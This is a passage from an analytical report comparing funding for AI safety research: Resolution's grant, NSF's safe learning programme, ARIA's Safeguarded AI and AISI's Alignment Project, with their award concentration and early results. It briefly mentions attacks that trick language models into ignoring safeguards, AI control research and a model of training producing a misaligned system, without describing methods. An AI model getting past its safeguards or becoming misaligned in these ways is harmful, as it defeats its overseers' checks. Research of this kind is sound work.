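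An example with invented numbers shows how much this could help. Suppose two independent projects each have a 0.1 chance of complete success and a 0.4 chance of partial success. If only complete success counts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. If two partial successes can always combine into a complete one, the chance rises by 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, to 0.35. If they combine only half the time, it rises to 0.27.

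Researchers in separate organisations can also combine their results by reading each other's papers and meeting at conferences. The founders object that this takes too long. If groups exchange ideas every six months and superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) arrives in three years, they will have only about six exchanges. The objection is much weaker for anyone who expects superintelligence in 20 years.

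The founders also favour a large organisation because they want AI systems to do much of the research, which requires a lot of computing power and strong engineers. Companies may also refuse to share their most advanced models with groups that can't keep them secure. A large organisation can pay for security once and use it for every line of research, and the founders expect it to attract large donations more easily. Irving thinks theoretical work is especially suitable for automation because a proof is either correct or not, which gives an AI system clear feedback to learn from.

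ARIA cancelled its machine learning organisation because of a forecast about AI progress similar to the one Resolution's founders used to justify creating a large organisation. The two decisions are compatible because Resolution plans to use existing models on a large scale without doing large training runs of its own.

According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $52 million of the $160 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the organisation needs, so Coefficient is staging about a third of the money within a single grant. The grant took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation, about as long as AISI's call was open for applications.

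The case against small grants is weaker when the obstacle is a shortage of researchers. Irving told 80,000 Hours that a few people working on one area can be a critical mass. At the £150,000 per researcher per year assumed earlier, an average Alignment Project grant pays one researcher for three years, and the largest standard grant pays three researchers for about two years. An open call can fund small teams like these, but it cannot provide a secure facility, a large engineering staff or heavy use of the best models unless the funder supplies them centrally.

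Putting every agenda in one organisation also creates risks that 60 separate grants avoid. All of Resolution's projects depend on the same managers and, for now, the same donor. They also rest on the assumption that AI can speed up alignment research in time, and the founders say they are not confident it can. To preserve some variety, they plan to give a handful of research directors wide freedom over hiring and research. Irving has ruled out putting everything into the most promising area if time runs short, mainly because extra computing brings diminishing returns in any one area.

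The founders also acknowledge some drawbacks for the rest of the field. Experienced alignment researchers are scarce, and Resolution will compete for them with pay well above what universities and most non-profits offer. It doesn't currently plan to train people early in their careers. Irving's team at AISI, by contrast, was betting on what he calls "field building", or bringing more researchers into alignment. An open call can therefore supply people and ideas that an organisation like Resolution needs but doesn't intend to develop itself. Resolution has set aside a small part of its grant to fund research elsewhere.

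So far this argument comes from people who were raising money and recruiting staff, and it rests mainly on their own experience of working together across AISI and Timaeus. It identifies real weaknesses of scattered grants, but a government could address several of them without merging the teams. AISI has priority access to leading models and could try to negotiate secure access for its grantees. It could also bring them together every month, at little cost compared with £27 million, so that an economist and a computer scientist working on the same problem could learn of each other's results before publication.

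## The US National Science Foundation's safe learning programme

NSF opened a call for AI safety research in February 2023, more than two years before AISI launched the Alignment Project. It funded about 20 projects, most of them on robots, vehicles and other machines rather than language models. Applicants could choose their own methods, but they had to define what "safe" meant for their system and explain how they would show that it met that definition. NSF has since closed the programme and does not appear to have replaced it.

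### The call and its co-funders

NSF planned to spend $20 million on about 18 awards, according to its call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023). Half the money was for proposals due in May 2023 and half for those due in January 2024. Only American universities and non-profit organisations could apply, and they chose between two sizes of project.

| Category | Budget | Length | Awards at each deadline |
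|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation | Up to $800,000 | Up to three years | Up to 5 |
| Synergy | $800,001 to $1.5 million | Up to four years | Up to 4 |

Synergy teams had to include an experiment on an actual system with machine learning components, or NSF would return the proposal without review.

NSF's partners were Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and the Good Ventures Foundation. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the programme. If the programme's $20 million includes that grant, philanthropy paid a quarter of the total and NSF paid $15 million. In that case, if NSF would otherwise have spent its share on different research, the $5 million grant moved $15 million of public money into AI safety.

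In return, the philanthropists let NSF make the decisions. They could observe the review, read anonymous reviews and panel summaries, and later see progress reports, but their employees could not take part in any proposal. The Alignment Project's rules, by contrast, let its funders score applications.

NSF had no short first stage, so every applicant wrote a project description of up to 15 pages, far more than AISI's first form required. NSF programme officers usually sent each proposal to between three and ten outside experts in its fields. The experts judged whether the work would advance knowledge and benefit society, NSF's criteria for all research, and whether its safety plan was sound. A programme officer then recommended a decision to a division director. Rejected applicants received the full text of their reviews, without the reviewers' names.

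NSF planned to make standard grants, and the call contains no procedure for moving money from a weak project to a strong one. The second deadline came less than eight months after the first, under the same rules and before the first projects could have produced much, so NSF had little chance to learn from the first round.

### A standard of evidence instead of a method

NSF would consider the programme a success if developers could explain informally why a system was safe in unpredictable surroundings, then support the explanation with rigorous evidence. Suppose a team wanted to build a robot that brings medicine to an older person at home. Under NSF's rules, its proposal would have to do the following:

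1. Describe the parts of the robot that learn, and explain why they suit the task.
2. Define safety for the whole robot in plain but precise English, for example as fewer than one collision with a person in 10,000 hours.
3. Explain why that property is critical.
4. State the conditions under which it holds, such as dry floors and working lights.
5. Provide a technique, at least partly automated, for establishing how far the robot meets the definition.
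6. Test the technique in rigorous simulations, in prototypes and on actual machines.

These requirements are similar to those of guaranteed safe AI, the agenda behind ARIA's programme. The definition of safety corresponds to the specification, the stated conditions to part of the world model, and the technique to the verifier. But each NSF team wrote its own version of each and could use statistics instead of proof. NSF thought it might be impossible to verify a learned component for every possible input.

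Statistical evidence can also take a long time to gather. To show with 95% confidence that the robot has fewer than one collision in 10,000 hours, a team relying only on trials would need about 30,000 hours without a collision, or nearly three and a half years of continuous running. A good simulator would shorten this considerably, but the team would then have to show that the simulator was realistic.

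Specifying the evidence required but not the method has a clear advantage over ARIA's design, because a team that uses statistical testing can still succeed if formal verification proves unworkable for learned systems. But the projects all assume that somebody can state precisely what safe behaviour is, which is much easier for a robot that must not hit people than for a chatbot that must not mislead them. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop for NSF's grantees and other researchers, describes safety as less well defined for chatbots and medical advice than for robots. NSF's standard therefore probably favoured some subjects over others.

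The call was broad in some respects. NSF's list of behaviours to prevent included "competently achieving unintended objectives", which is close to a definition of misalignment. NSF also suggested that some teams might need to inspect a model's internal logic, as interpretability researchers do, but none of its summaries of the first 11 projects mentions such work. It excluded research on defending systems against attackers, which would rule out most work on users who trick a language model into ignoring its safeguards.

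### What NSF funded

In the first round, NSF gave $10.9 million to 11 projects, two more than it had planned, with an average award of about $990,000. NSF appears to have made no similar announcement for the second round. The schedule for the ASSET Center's *NSF Workshop on the Science of Safe AI*, held in February 2025, lists 21 short talks by the programme's grantees. Nine of the talks match no first-round project, so they probably come from second-round projects.

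Other records support this for several of the nine. CPS-VO, an online hub for research on machines that software controls, gives NSF award numbers for two of them, one on testing self-driving cars and one on combining different kinds of machine learning. Both run from October 2024 to September 2027. Amounts are available for three more:

- $1,499,417 for robots that help older people live at home, according to the University of New Hampshire's *Learning Safe Policy from Human Demonstrations to Support Robot-Assisted Aging-in-Place*. This is $583 below the limit for a Synergy project.
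- $800,000, exactly the limit for a Foundation project, for safe graph neural networks, which learn from data about connections such as payments between accounts. Adams (2024), in *Illinois team receives NSF grant for safe graph neural networks*, reported this award.
- $439,425 for learning safely from human feedback, according to the CV of Daniel Brown of the University of Utah.

These three total $2.7 million, about 30% of the $9.1 million left in NSF's plan after the first round. The second round may also have had more than nine winners, because a project can win without having a matching talk, as Princeton's did in the first round.

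The table sorts the 20 projects by main subject, using NSF's summaries for the first round and mostly talk titles and slides for the second. Some could fit in more than one row.

| Main subject | First round | Second round (probable) |
|---|---|---|
| Robots, vehicles, power grids and other control systems | 8 | 4 |
| Generative AI and other large models | 2 | 1 |
| Learning what people want | 0 | 2 |
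| Other | 1 | 2 |

At most three of the 20 projects were mainly about large language models. One of these, at Harvard, was on mathematical assurances that systems like ChatGPT will behave as intended.

A project by Nikolai Matni and George Pappas at the University of Pennsylvania is more typical. They planned to test it on a four-legged robot that searches for people in rough terrain and bad weather. Mallon (2023) explains in *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants* that they first train the robot on problems they can predict, including the worst ones they can think of. Once in use, the robot has to recognise situations unlike anything in its training and balance caution against the value of finding out more. What it learns goes into the next round of training. They also want a theory of which data matter most for safety, since data from one slip on an oily patch may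 be more useful than data from hours of walking on flat ground.

Hoang-Dung Tran at Nebraska and Weiming Xiang at Augusta are working on verification itself. A large neural network is hard to verify because its many units interact. *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems* (Xiang, 2025) describes one solution, which is to divide a task into regions and train a small network for each, with rules for switching between them. In one test, several networks of 20 units each replaced a single network of 200. The project also covers compression, which developers use to make networks run faster. Xiang calculates the largest difference between the outputs of the original and compressed networks over every permitted input. If the original keeps a robot arm at least 5 cm from a person and compression can move the arm by at most 1 cm, the compressed version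 keeps the arm at least 4 cm away.

Brown's project is much closer to alignment, and *High-Confidence Guarantees for Safe Reward and Policy Learning Under Uncertainty* (Brown, 2025) presents it in those terms. A robot that watches someone clear a table has to infer what the person wants, but the same demonstrations could fit several goals, such as speed or not spilling anything. Brown wants to put a probabilistic limit on how badly the robot could do given this uncertainty. For example, if its plan works well under goals that together have a 96% probability, the robot can be 96% confident in the plan. It can then act, or ask for another demonstration if that confidence is too low. Brown also plans "unit tests" for alignment, modelled on the short checks that programmers run on pieces of software.

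NSF's grantees used the word "safe" in very different ways. *NetSafe* (Tong and He, 2025) treats a graph neural network as safe if it keeps performing well when its data are disturbed or change over time. *Long-Term Safety for Human-AI Ecosystem* (Zhang, 2025) studies people who change their behaviour in response to an algorithm, such as welfare applicants who manipulate their data to qualify. *Efficient Model Editing for Safe Information Localization and Stitching* (Zhao, 2025) is about combining what several versions of a large model have learned by adding up the changes that training made to each.

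Perhaps four of the 20 projects are clearly about alignment: Brown's, the Harvard project, one at Oregon State on matching an AI agent's norms to people's, and one at UCLA and Illinois on generative models. Counting the whole $20 million as alignment funding would overstate what the US government has spent on alignment.

### Established researchers or new ones?

According to *Science of Safe AI*, most of the programme's investigators came from control theory, formal methods or the study of cyber-physical systems (software-controlled machines such as cars and power grids). Researchers in these fields had worked on safety long before the call. NSF had a separate programme for cyber-physical systems, which was making awards in 2024, so some of these researchers could also apply there for funding for similar work.

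Individual projects fit this picture. Naira Hovakimyan's project on autonomous systems at Illinois has a partner in South Carolina who was once a postdoctoral researcher in Hovakimyan's laboratory, as Tucker reported for the university. The abstract of another project, CPS-VO's *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches*, repeats a sentence from NSF's call almost word for word. Applicants often echo a funder's language, so the repetition is only weak evidence that the project relabelled existing work.

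Brown is a counterexample to the relabelling theory. Brown had published on verifying alignment in 2021, so NSF was supporting someone already working on the problem rather than a newcomer. Control engineers may have been doing something new if the grant led them to study neural networks instead of simpler controllers. Knowing how to keep an aircraft within safe limits is useful for that work.

The mix probably depended on who applied as well as on peer review, since reviewers can choose only among the proposals they receive. The requirement for precise, end-to-end safety properties probably attracted control engineers, as did the larger grants for teams that could experiment on real systems, since robotics laboratories already had the equipment. However, because NSF matched reviewers to each proposal's field, the review process did not particularly favour newcomers. To separate these effects,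 NSF would need to publish how many applications came from each field and what the rejected applicants did next.

The grantees' meeting was partly an attempt to broaden the programme. Its organisers invited specialists in machine learning theory and language models, and one of the four discussion groups covered attacks on language models and AI agents, even though NSF had excluded research on attackers two years earlier. The resulting report proposed a wider research programme that also included people who study how humans use AI. It argued for public money on the grounds that companies give safety less priority because they find it hard to profit from.

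### US public funding since the programme

NSF did not hold a third round, and its *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* page now lists the programme as archived. Research continues under the existing grants. Each team must give NSF a public summary of its outcomes within 120 days of finishing, or by late January 2028 for projects that end in September 2027.

NSF had only ever planned two deadlines for the programme, so budget cuts do not explain its end, but they may help to explain why it has no successor. In its 2026 budget request, the Trump administration proposed cutting NSF's funding from about $9 billion to $3.9 billion. Congress rejected most of that cut, but an agency facing such a proposal has little reason to start new programmes outside the administration's priorities.

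NSF still supports some related work through general competitions. *OpenTrustLLM* is a one-year project at Lehigh University, with an estimated budget of $300,000, to turn a tool for evaluating language models into a shared open-source platform. *Safety, Human-(mis)alignment, and Interaction-awareness in Control*, an award for early-career researchers, covers machines that must respond to people's changing behaviour. NSF reserves no money for AI safety in these competitions, so safety proposals must compete with other research.

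NSF's newer plans put more emphasis on scientific progress and competitiveness. The agency has announced over $1.5 billion for foundational research and invited teams working on AI for physical systems to apply to its X-Labs initiative. The summary of the page for its AI focus area, "Super Intelligence", lists discoveries, American business, the workforce and economic competitiveness as aims, but not safety.

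In July 2025, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* proposed a new public programme on interpretability, AI control and robustness. It recommended that DARPA lead the programme, together with NSF and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). These subjects are closer to alignment than most of what NSF had funded. It is unclear whether DARPA has started the programme.

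DARPA was already funding some research of this kind. In 2024 it gave Guy Van den Broeck of UCLA $2.8 million over three years to develop trustworthy AI that combines neural networks with symbolic reasoning, according to UCLA Samueli's *UCLA Computer Scientist Receives $2.8M DARPA Grant to Demonstrate New AI Model* (2024). The grant is nearly twice the largest available under NSF's call, but DARPA awarded it a year before the Action Plan, so it is not evidence that DARPA has taken over NSF's role. CAISI, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, mainly tests models and develops standards, and is not an obvious source of university grants.

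Philanthropists can also fund universities without going through NSF. In September 2025, TDAI, a data research institute at Ohio State University, announced that the computer scientist Huan Sun had received two AI safety grants directly from Open Philanthropy (TDAI, 2025). A philanthropist who makes direct grants can choose the research but gives up the chance to draw NSF's own money into the field.

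## How concentrated the awards are

Whether a programme is focused or open is a poor guide to how much any one team receives. ARIA's focused programme, Safeguarded AI, started with theory agreements in 2024 that averaged about £250,000, compared with about £450,000 for grants from AISI's open call, the Alignment Project. But by June 2026, four organisations held 59% of the Safeguarded AI money in ARIA's published award lists, and one of them held nearly a quarter.

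### Budget shares and the effective number of awards

An award's budget share is its size divided by the programme's total. If the shares are s₁, s₂ and so on, the effective number of awards is

1 / (s₁² + s₂² + …)

The effective number of awards is the number of equal-sized awards that would give the same concentration. Suppose a £10 million programme makes awards of £6 million, £2 million and £2 million. The shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, their squares add up to 0.44, and the effective number is 1/0.44 = 2.3. The programme has three awards but is only slightly less concentrated than one with two equal awards.

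The same formula can give an effective number of agendas. If the £6 million award and one of the £2 million awards both go to formal verification, verification has a share of 0.8 and the effective number is 1.5. Counting proofs about software and proofs about neural networks as separate agendas could raise it to 2.3. The result therefore depends heavily on how finely the research is divided.

### Average awards

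Dalrymple had planned to spend up to £3.5 million on theory in the first year, through 10 to 16 awards. ARIA chose 22 projects and spent more than planned. Its *Procurement Pipeline* (2024), a quarterly list of contracts and grants over £25,000, has 21 Safeguarded AI agreements from August and September 2024, excluding one duplicate row. ARIA signed another with University College London (UCL) that November. The 22 agreements total £5.5 million, an average of £251,000.

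ARIA's list gives the programme but not the project. The recipients still closely match the theory teams in Dalrymple's programme. One company, Hashberg, has no agreement in the list, and Topos, a research institute specialising in applied category theory, has separate agreements for its British and American branches. The University of Oxford's *ARIA-funded research projects set to facilitate advancements in AI* gives similar sums for the university's three projects.

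| Round | Awards | Total | Average | Effective number of awards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIA theory, 2024 | 22 | £5.5m | £251,000 | 15 |
| Alignment Project | 60 | £27m | £450,000 | 29–60 |
| NSF, first round | 11 | $10.9m (£8.1m) | $991,000 (£740,000) | 7.5–11 |
| ARIA cybersecurity, 2026 | 8 | £22m | £2.75m | Nearly 8 |

Only the theory figure is calculated from individual award amounts. For the other rounds, the limits on award size give a range of possible figures. Alignment Project grants were between £50,000 and £1 million, according to the AI Security Institute. The most uneven way to divide £27 million within those limits is 25 grants of £1 million, one of £300,000 and 34 of £50,000, which gives an effective number of 29. Even then, the open call would be much less concentrated by team than any of the other rounds.

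Some of its grants are far below the average. Four Canadian projects will each receive $165,000 for one year, with a possible second year (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). If these are Canadian dollars, that is about £90,000, a fifth of the average.

ARIA's theory awards and the Alignment Project's grants also differ less per year than in total. All but one of the theory agreements were for 12 months. If a typical Alignment Project grant lasts two years, it provides £225,000 a year, slightly less than ARIA's £251,000.

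### ARIA's later awards

ARIA made larger awards as the programme went on. Ten agreements from December 2024 to March 2025 appear to be the application pilots, since they total the planned £5.4 million. In summer 2025, it signed contracts of £4.0 million with Obsidian Systems, a software company; £3.2 million with Ink & Switch, an independent research laboratory; and £3.0 million with HASH, according to ARIA's *Procurement Pipeline* (2025).

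In 2026 ARIA enlarged several agreements. Its *Procurement Pipeline* (2026) shows that in April it raised HASH's December 2024 contract from £0.8 million to £6.5 million and Ink & Switch's contract to £4.9 million. The British branch of Topos had started with a theory grant of £475,000, which ARIA more than doubled in January and raised to £1.9 million in May.

| Recipient | Safeguarded AI agreements to June 2026 | Share |
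|---|---|---|
| HASH | £9.6m | 24% |
| Ink & Switch | £4.9m | 12% |
| Topos (both branches) | £4.8m | 12% |
| Obsidian Systems | £4.0m | 10% |
| University of Birmingham | £2.7m | 7% |
| University of Oxford | £2.3m | 6% |
| 30 others | £11.3m | 29% |

The table's total of £39.6 million is probably too low. It covers July 2024 to June 2026, except October to December 2025. It includes an increase to an agreement only if the earlier value matches an agreement already listed under Safeguarded AI. That rule excludes £1.5 million for UCL and the American branch of Topos, some or all of which may belong to the programme. The sums for the first quarter exclude VAT, while later ones include it where it applies.

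The theory round had 17 recipients, and the effective number of recipients was 10.4. By June 2026 there were 36 recipients, but the effective number had fallen to 9.0. The universities' share also fell, from 71% of the theory money to 26% of the total awarded by June 2026. About a third of that total went to organisations based outside the UK, most of them American.

The eight cybersecurity projects probably reversed part of this trend. If they all went to new recipients in equal amounts, the effective number would rise to about 16. They would bring the total to £61.6 million, slightly above the programme's official £59 million, but VAT could explain the difference. Under the original plan, the £18 million machine learning award would have kept the effective number below 11, no matter how ARIA divided the rest.

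ARIA's awards resemble the simple model's best plan for expensive agendas, which is to start with several cheap pilots and then concentrate the money. HASH's first contract grew eightfold. Galois, a formal verification company, received £177,000 in July 2025 from a separate fund for small projects related to the programme. Eleven months later, ARIA raised Galois's contract to £3.4 million. By August 2026, seven of the theory projects in Dalrymple's programme had closed and 15 were still active, so ARIA must have extended most of the one-year grants.

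ARIA's approach only partly resembles the model, because the model's pilots test different agendas and ARIA was mostly choosing among teams that shared one. ARIA's lists describe the increases as changes in scope, duration or value, but don't record how well the teams had done. HASH's extra money may also pay for work that its pilot didn't test, because ARIA was expanding its tools at the time.

The fund that first supported Galois also supported other research agendas. Its 14 awards totalled £4.6 million before the Galois contract grew, and one was £500,000 to Redwood Research, which works on AI control.

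### Could any team afford a useful project?

At the £150,000 per researcher per year assumed earlier, three possible minimum budgets are:

- **Theory:** three researchers for two years, with little computing, cost £0.9 million.
- **Experiments:** five researchers for two years and £1 million of computing cost £2.5 million.
- **A large group:** 13 researchers for three years cost £5.9 million before computing.

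These are illustrative, and a brilliant mathematician working alone might need far less. But they show what kinds of work each programme could pay for in full.

The Alignment Project could fund the theory team only with a grant close to the £1 million maximum. The average grant pays for three researcher-years, half of what that team needs. To reach the budget for experiments, a team with a £1 million grant would need another £1.5 million in computing credits, 30% of what AWS offered the whole project.

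NSF's maximum of $1.5 million, about £1.1 million, also covers the theory team but not the experiments. Its average award is too small for either, and many teams had to share theirs between institutions. Six of the 11 first-round projects that NSF announced involve more than one institution. One award pays for work at Michigan, Arizona State and Ohio State. An average-sized award split evenly among the three would give each university about £250,000.

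None of ARIA's first theory grants reached £0.9 million either. The largest was £682,000, for two years of work on categorical probability at Oxford. By June 2026, HASH, Ink & Switch and Obsidian had each passed the £2.5 million needed for experiments, as had Topos if its branches count as one team. The average cybersecurity project also exceeds that amount, but only HASH had enough for the large group.

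Only ARIA could therefore pay for a substantial engineering team by itself. That matters less for established academics, whose universities may already pay their salaries and provide equipment. A £450,000 grant might bring a Stanford professor's existing group above the minimum but would leave a new group well below it. Measuring this properly would require knowing each team's total funding.

### Sorting the projects by agenda

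A project counts here as mathematical-guarantee work if, according to its title or public summary, it will produce a proof, guarantee or formal verification of how a system will behave, or a tool for producing one. All 22 of ARIA's theory projects qualify, because each contributes to the common language for models and proofs. So do six of the 11 first-round NSF projects, including the one at Harvard on language models. NSF let applicants choose their methods, but its call asked for precise definitions of safety, which is probably why more than half of the winners offered some kind of guarantee.

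The Alignment Project is harder to classify. Together, the AI Security Institute, CIFAR and Stanford University describe nine of its 60 projects. Of those nine, only Zhijing Jin's project at the University of Toronto clearly meets the rule. Jin will use game theory to seek provable guarantees about groups of AI agents.

A looser rule would count any project whose main product is mathematical or statistical theory about how AI systems behave. That adds five more, for a total of six out of nine:

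- Bergemann and Morris's work on the economics of incentives.
- Ben Van Roy's model of how training could produce a catastrophically misaligned system.
- John Duchi's study of the data an AI agent needs in order to reflect people's honest preferences.
- Linglong Kong's statistical framework for judging whether corrective training can be trusted.
- Bei Jiang's methods for estimating failure rates too low for ordinary tests to detect.

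The other three are LawZero's Scientist AI, the Stanford training algorithm, and Yonatan Kahn's use of simulated particle physics data to study how AI systems learn. The nine come from several disciplines, including economics, physics, statistics and computer science, but they are not a random sample, because AISI chose three to show variety and the others come from one country and one university.

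ARIA's theory projects vary more than a single category suggests. Judging by their titles, nine use category theory, a branch of mathematics about how structures fit together. Six concern methods for verifying systems, five concern languages or models for describing processes, and two apply learning theory or ideas from physics. If these were four separate agendas, the effective number based on project counts would be 3.3 instead of 1.

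When considering what happens if an agenda fails, it is more appropriate to treat the four groups as one category. If nobody can write an adequate world model or safety specification, all four would lose most of their value for AI safety, though some of the mathematics would remain useful. A narrower failure, such as a dead end in category theory, might not affect the verification projects.

### The UK's two programmes as one portfolio

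Safeguarded AI's £59 million and the Alignment Project's £27 million total £86 million. ARIA's 2024 call for work on social questions offered £3.4 million of the Safeguarded AI money. The remaining £55.6 million, or 94% of that programme, counts here as support for mathematical guarantees. ARIA also planned a later £1 million for social questions, which would lower the shares below by one or two percentage points. The share for the whole portfolio depends on how much of the Alignment Project's open call also counts as support for mathematical guarantees.

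| Part of the Alignment Project counted | Mathematical-guarantee work | Share of £86m |
|---|---|---|
| None | £55.6m | 65% |
| One project in nine (strict rule) | £58.6m | 68% |
| Six projects in nine (looser rule) | £73.6m | 86% |

These figures are based on the assumptions that the nine known projects are typical of the 60 and that grants are equal in size. The first row does not depend on either assumption, so mathematical guarantees receive well over half of the money even if both are wrong. With a share of 68%, the effective number of agendas cannot exceed 2.2, even if every other project follows a different approach.

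Whether to include cybersecurity affects the share almost as much as the rule for the open call does. If the £22 million for verified software does not count as alignment research, the portfolio shrinks to £64 million and the share under the strict rule falls to 57%.

The portfolio also includes money that did not come from the British government. Removing OpenAI's £5.6 million raises the strict figure from 68% to 72%, and removing the money from other companies, philanthropists and foreign governments would raise it further. ARIA's contribution to the Alignment Project may be counted twice if it came out of Safeguarded AI. Adding the £120 million promised to AISI in October 2026 would cut the strict figure to 28% if none of it went to mathematical guarantees, but much of that money is for testing and standards.

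This balance came from two separate decisions, and neither funder had to aim for it. To bring the share down to half under the strict rule, AISI would have needed an open call of about £67 million, more than twice the size of the one it held. The £58.6 million, about $79 million, is spread over several years and is less than a quarter of what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety and related work in 2025 alone. Bringing the share down would make sense if the British government were the only funder, but if private donors keep putting most of their money into other approaches, the UK's heavy commitment to guarantees makes funding worldwide more varied.

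## Early research results

NSF made its first safe learning awards in 2023, ARIA signed its first Safeguarded AI agreements in August 2024, and AISI announced the Alignment Project's grants in February 2026. Much of the work in ARIA's programme started later than the programme itself.

| Work | Start | Time running by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NSF, first round | 2023 | About 3 years |
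| ARIA theory | August–September 2024 | Just over 2 years |
| NSF, second round | October 2024, where known | About 2 years |
| ARIA application pilots | December 2024 to March 2025 | Planned to end by March 2026 |
| ARIA toolkit contracts | Summer 2025 | Nearly 18 months |
| Alignment Project | February 2026 | At most 10 months |
| ARIA cybersecurity | September 2026 | About 3 months |

ARIA's grantees have so far produced mathematics and modelling software, but apparently no working system with the kind of guarantee that ARIA set out to demonstrate. The Alignment Project has produced little so far apart from one striking experiment on language models. An AI company has done some of what ARIA's newest projects are attempting, and on a large scale.

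### Safety certificates that fit together

*Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (Capucci and Myers, 2026) works out the mathematics of a rule for combining separate checks on the components of a large system. A power grid, for example, has too many parts to check as a whole. Ten components with 100 possible states each have 10²⁰ combined states, but checking them one at a time involves only 1,000. Separate checks aren't enough on their own, because each component's behaviour depends on its neighbours. Capucci and Myers each lead a theory project in Safeguarded AI, and they credit both ARIA grants.

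Assume-guarantee reasoning is an established technique that gives every component an assumption about its inputs and a guarantee about its outputs. An engineer then checks two statements:

1. If the component is in a safe state and its input meets the assumption, its next state is also safe.
2. If the component is in a safe state, its output meets the guarantee.

Suppose a power station never produces more than 500 megawatts as long as its fuel supply is steady, and a power line never overheats as long as it receives at most 500 megawatts. The station's guarantee satisfies the line's assumption, so an engineer can conclude that both are safe whenever the fuel supply is steady, without examining the combined system.

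Capucci and Myers extend this to quantities that change continuously, such as the speed of a generator. Engineers often prove that such a system is stable by finding a Lyapunov function, a measure of distance from the desired state that falls over time. If x is the error in a generator's speed and a is a disturbance from outside, a very simple model is

dx/dt = −x + a

Let V = x²/2. Its rate of change is −x² + ax, which is at most −V + a²/2. V therefore falls whenever it is larger than a²/2, so the error x shrinks until it is about the size of the disturbance a.

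Suppose a second generator, with error y, takes its input from the first, so that dy/dt = −y + x. Its function, U = y²/2, changes at a rate of at most −U + V. Adding the two functions doesn't give a certificate for the pair, because the −V term that made V fall cancels out, leaving a rate of at most −U + a²/2. Counting the first generator twice solves the problem. The rate for 2V + U is at most −V − U + a², so the total falls whenever V + U is larger than a², and both errors shrink until they are at most about the size of the outside disturbance. Capucci and Myers give general conditions under which certificates combine. One is that each component has enough slack, which here means that it settles fast enough to absorb what its neighbours pass on.

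The result is still far from verifying a grid. Engineers would have to find a certificate for every component, and Capucci and Myers leave software that uses their method to future work. Generators also follow well-known physics, unlike much of what a world model would have to describe. A method for combining certificates would be useful for checking any large system that an AI controls, although the work is not specific to AI.

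The paper offers some evidence for funding many teams to work on one agenda. Capucci and Myers thank Mirco Giacobbe and David Corfield, who lead other theory projects listed on ARIA's *Funded projects* page. They also plan to use supermartingale certificates, the subject of Giacobbe's project, to cover requirements about a system's whole history, such as "every fault is eventually repaired". These certificates play a similar role to Lyapunov functions, but for systems with random behaviour.

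ARIA wanted the theory teams' work to end in a single, dissertation-length definition of the programme's languages. It was originally due in September 2026. That month ARIA still described it as an intended output, though it may not have updated the wording.

### Tools for building models

In June 2026 the Topos Institute, one of the largest recipients of ARIA funding, released a new version of CatColab, a website where people build mathematical models together. Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.6* (2026) includes an example with foxes, rabbits and grass. The user builds a model of a predator and its prey, makes two copies, and joins them at the rabbits, which eat grass in one copy and are eaten by foxes in the other. Dalrymple had hoped to join models of epidemics and electricity grids in much the same way.

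In the new version of CatColab, users can combine models in every modelling language the software supports, write and simulate their own differential equations, and return to any earlier version of a model. These features cover part of what ARIA needs for world models. None of them checks a safety proof, and a link to more advanced simulation software is only a proof of concept.

ARIA's grantees have also released Petrinaut, an editor for Petri nets. A Petri net represents a process as tokens moving between places. In a model of vaccine deliveries, each token could be a batch of vaccine, and the places could be a cold store, a lorry and a pharmacy. A rule might let a batch leave the store only when a refrigerated lorry is free. Software could then search for any sequence of steps that leaves a batch in the heat.

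The Safeguarded AI repository on GitHub lists several features as in progress, including help from AI agents, a way to elicit specifications from experts, and a way to compare versions of a net. Dalrymple's original workflow depended on functions like these. The repository also contains two small utilities for programmers who use AI coding assistants. These utilities are useful but a minor part of what ARIA promised.

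CatColab can import models from Petrinaut, although Topos calls this feature experimental. ARIA hoped to encourage such connections by funding shared infrastructure instead of separate small grants.

### The pharmaceutical supply-chain project

ARIA funded nine teams to try out applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). HASH's work on pharmaceutical supply chains is the pilot ARIA has publicised most. The team interviewed people in the industry, then built a library of models and, according to ARIA's programme page, "identified and validated" the most promising uses.

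ARIA doesn't explain on that page what the validation involved or give figures for money saved, shortages avoided or mistakes caught. The project so far shows that a small company can get experts to describe a complicated process and turn their answers into models. It doesn't yet show that an AI system using those models makes better decisions, or that anyone can put a reliable limit on its errors. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* sets the aim of making AI dependable enough for fields where the benefits would reach hundreds of millions of pounds a year.

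A convincing test would compare the AI system's plans with the companies' existing ones and check how often the model's assumptions failed. Suppose the team guaranteed that each medicine had less than a 1% chance of running out in any month. To support that figure with 95% confidence by observation alone, the team would need about 300 product-months without a shortage, such as 50 medicines observed for six months. This assumes shortages are independent, which is doubtful when several medicines come from the same factory.

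### The cybersecurity projects

ARIA does not appear to have published any results from its eight cybersecurity projects. If the teams started on 1 September, they had completed one eight-week sprint by early December and were near the end of the building phase of another. The red team would have attacked their work only once.

These projects should be easier to judge than the supply-chain pilot, because anyone will be able to run a proof checker on the proofs the teams must publish.

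### Early results from NSF's grantees

NSF's programme is the oldest of the three, and its grantees presented technical results at their meeting in February 2025. For example, Xiang tested replacing a single neural network of 200 units with several networks of 20 units each. In many common networks, each unit is either on or off for a given input. A network of 200 units has up to 2²⁰⁰ combinations of active units, about 10⁶⁰, whereas one of 20 units has up to about a million. A verifier doesn't normally have to try every combination, but the difference explains why dividing a network can make a proof much easier.

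This could be useful for a robot arm, whose movements an engineer can divide into regions. It is much less clear how to divide everything people might ask a language model, and language models are far larger. Xiang's work on compression may carry over better in principle, since developers compress language models too, but the largest possible change in a model's output also becomes harder to calculate as the model grows.

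The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) also identifies gaps in the programme's coverage and lists two further areas as critical: theory that would give stronger guarantees about learning algorithms at the design stage, and work to make large general-purpose models more accurate and more logical.

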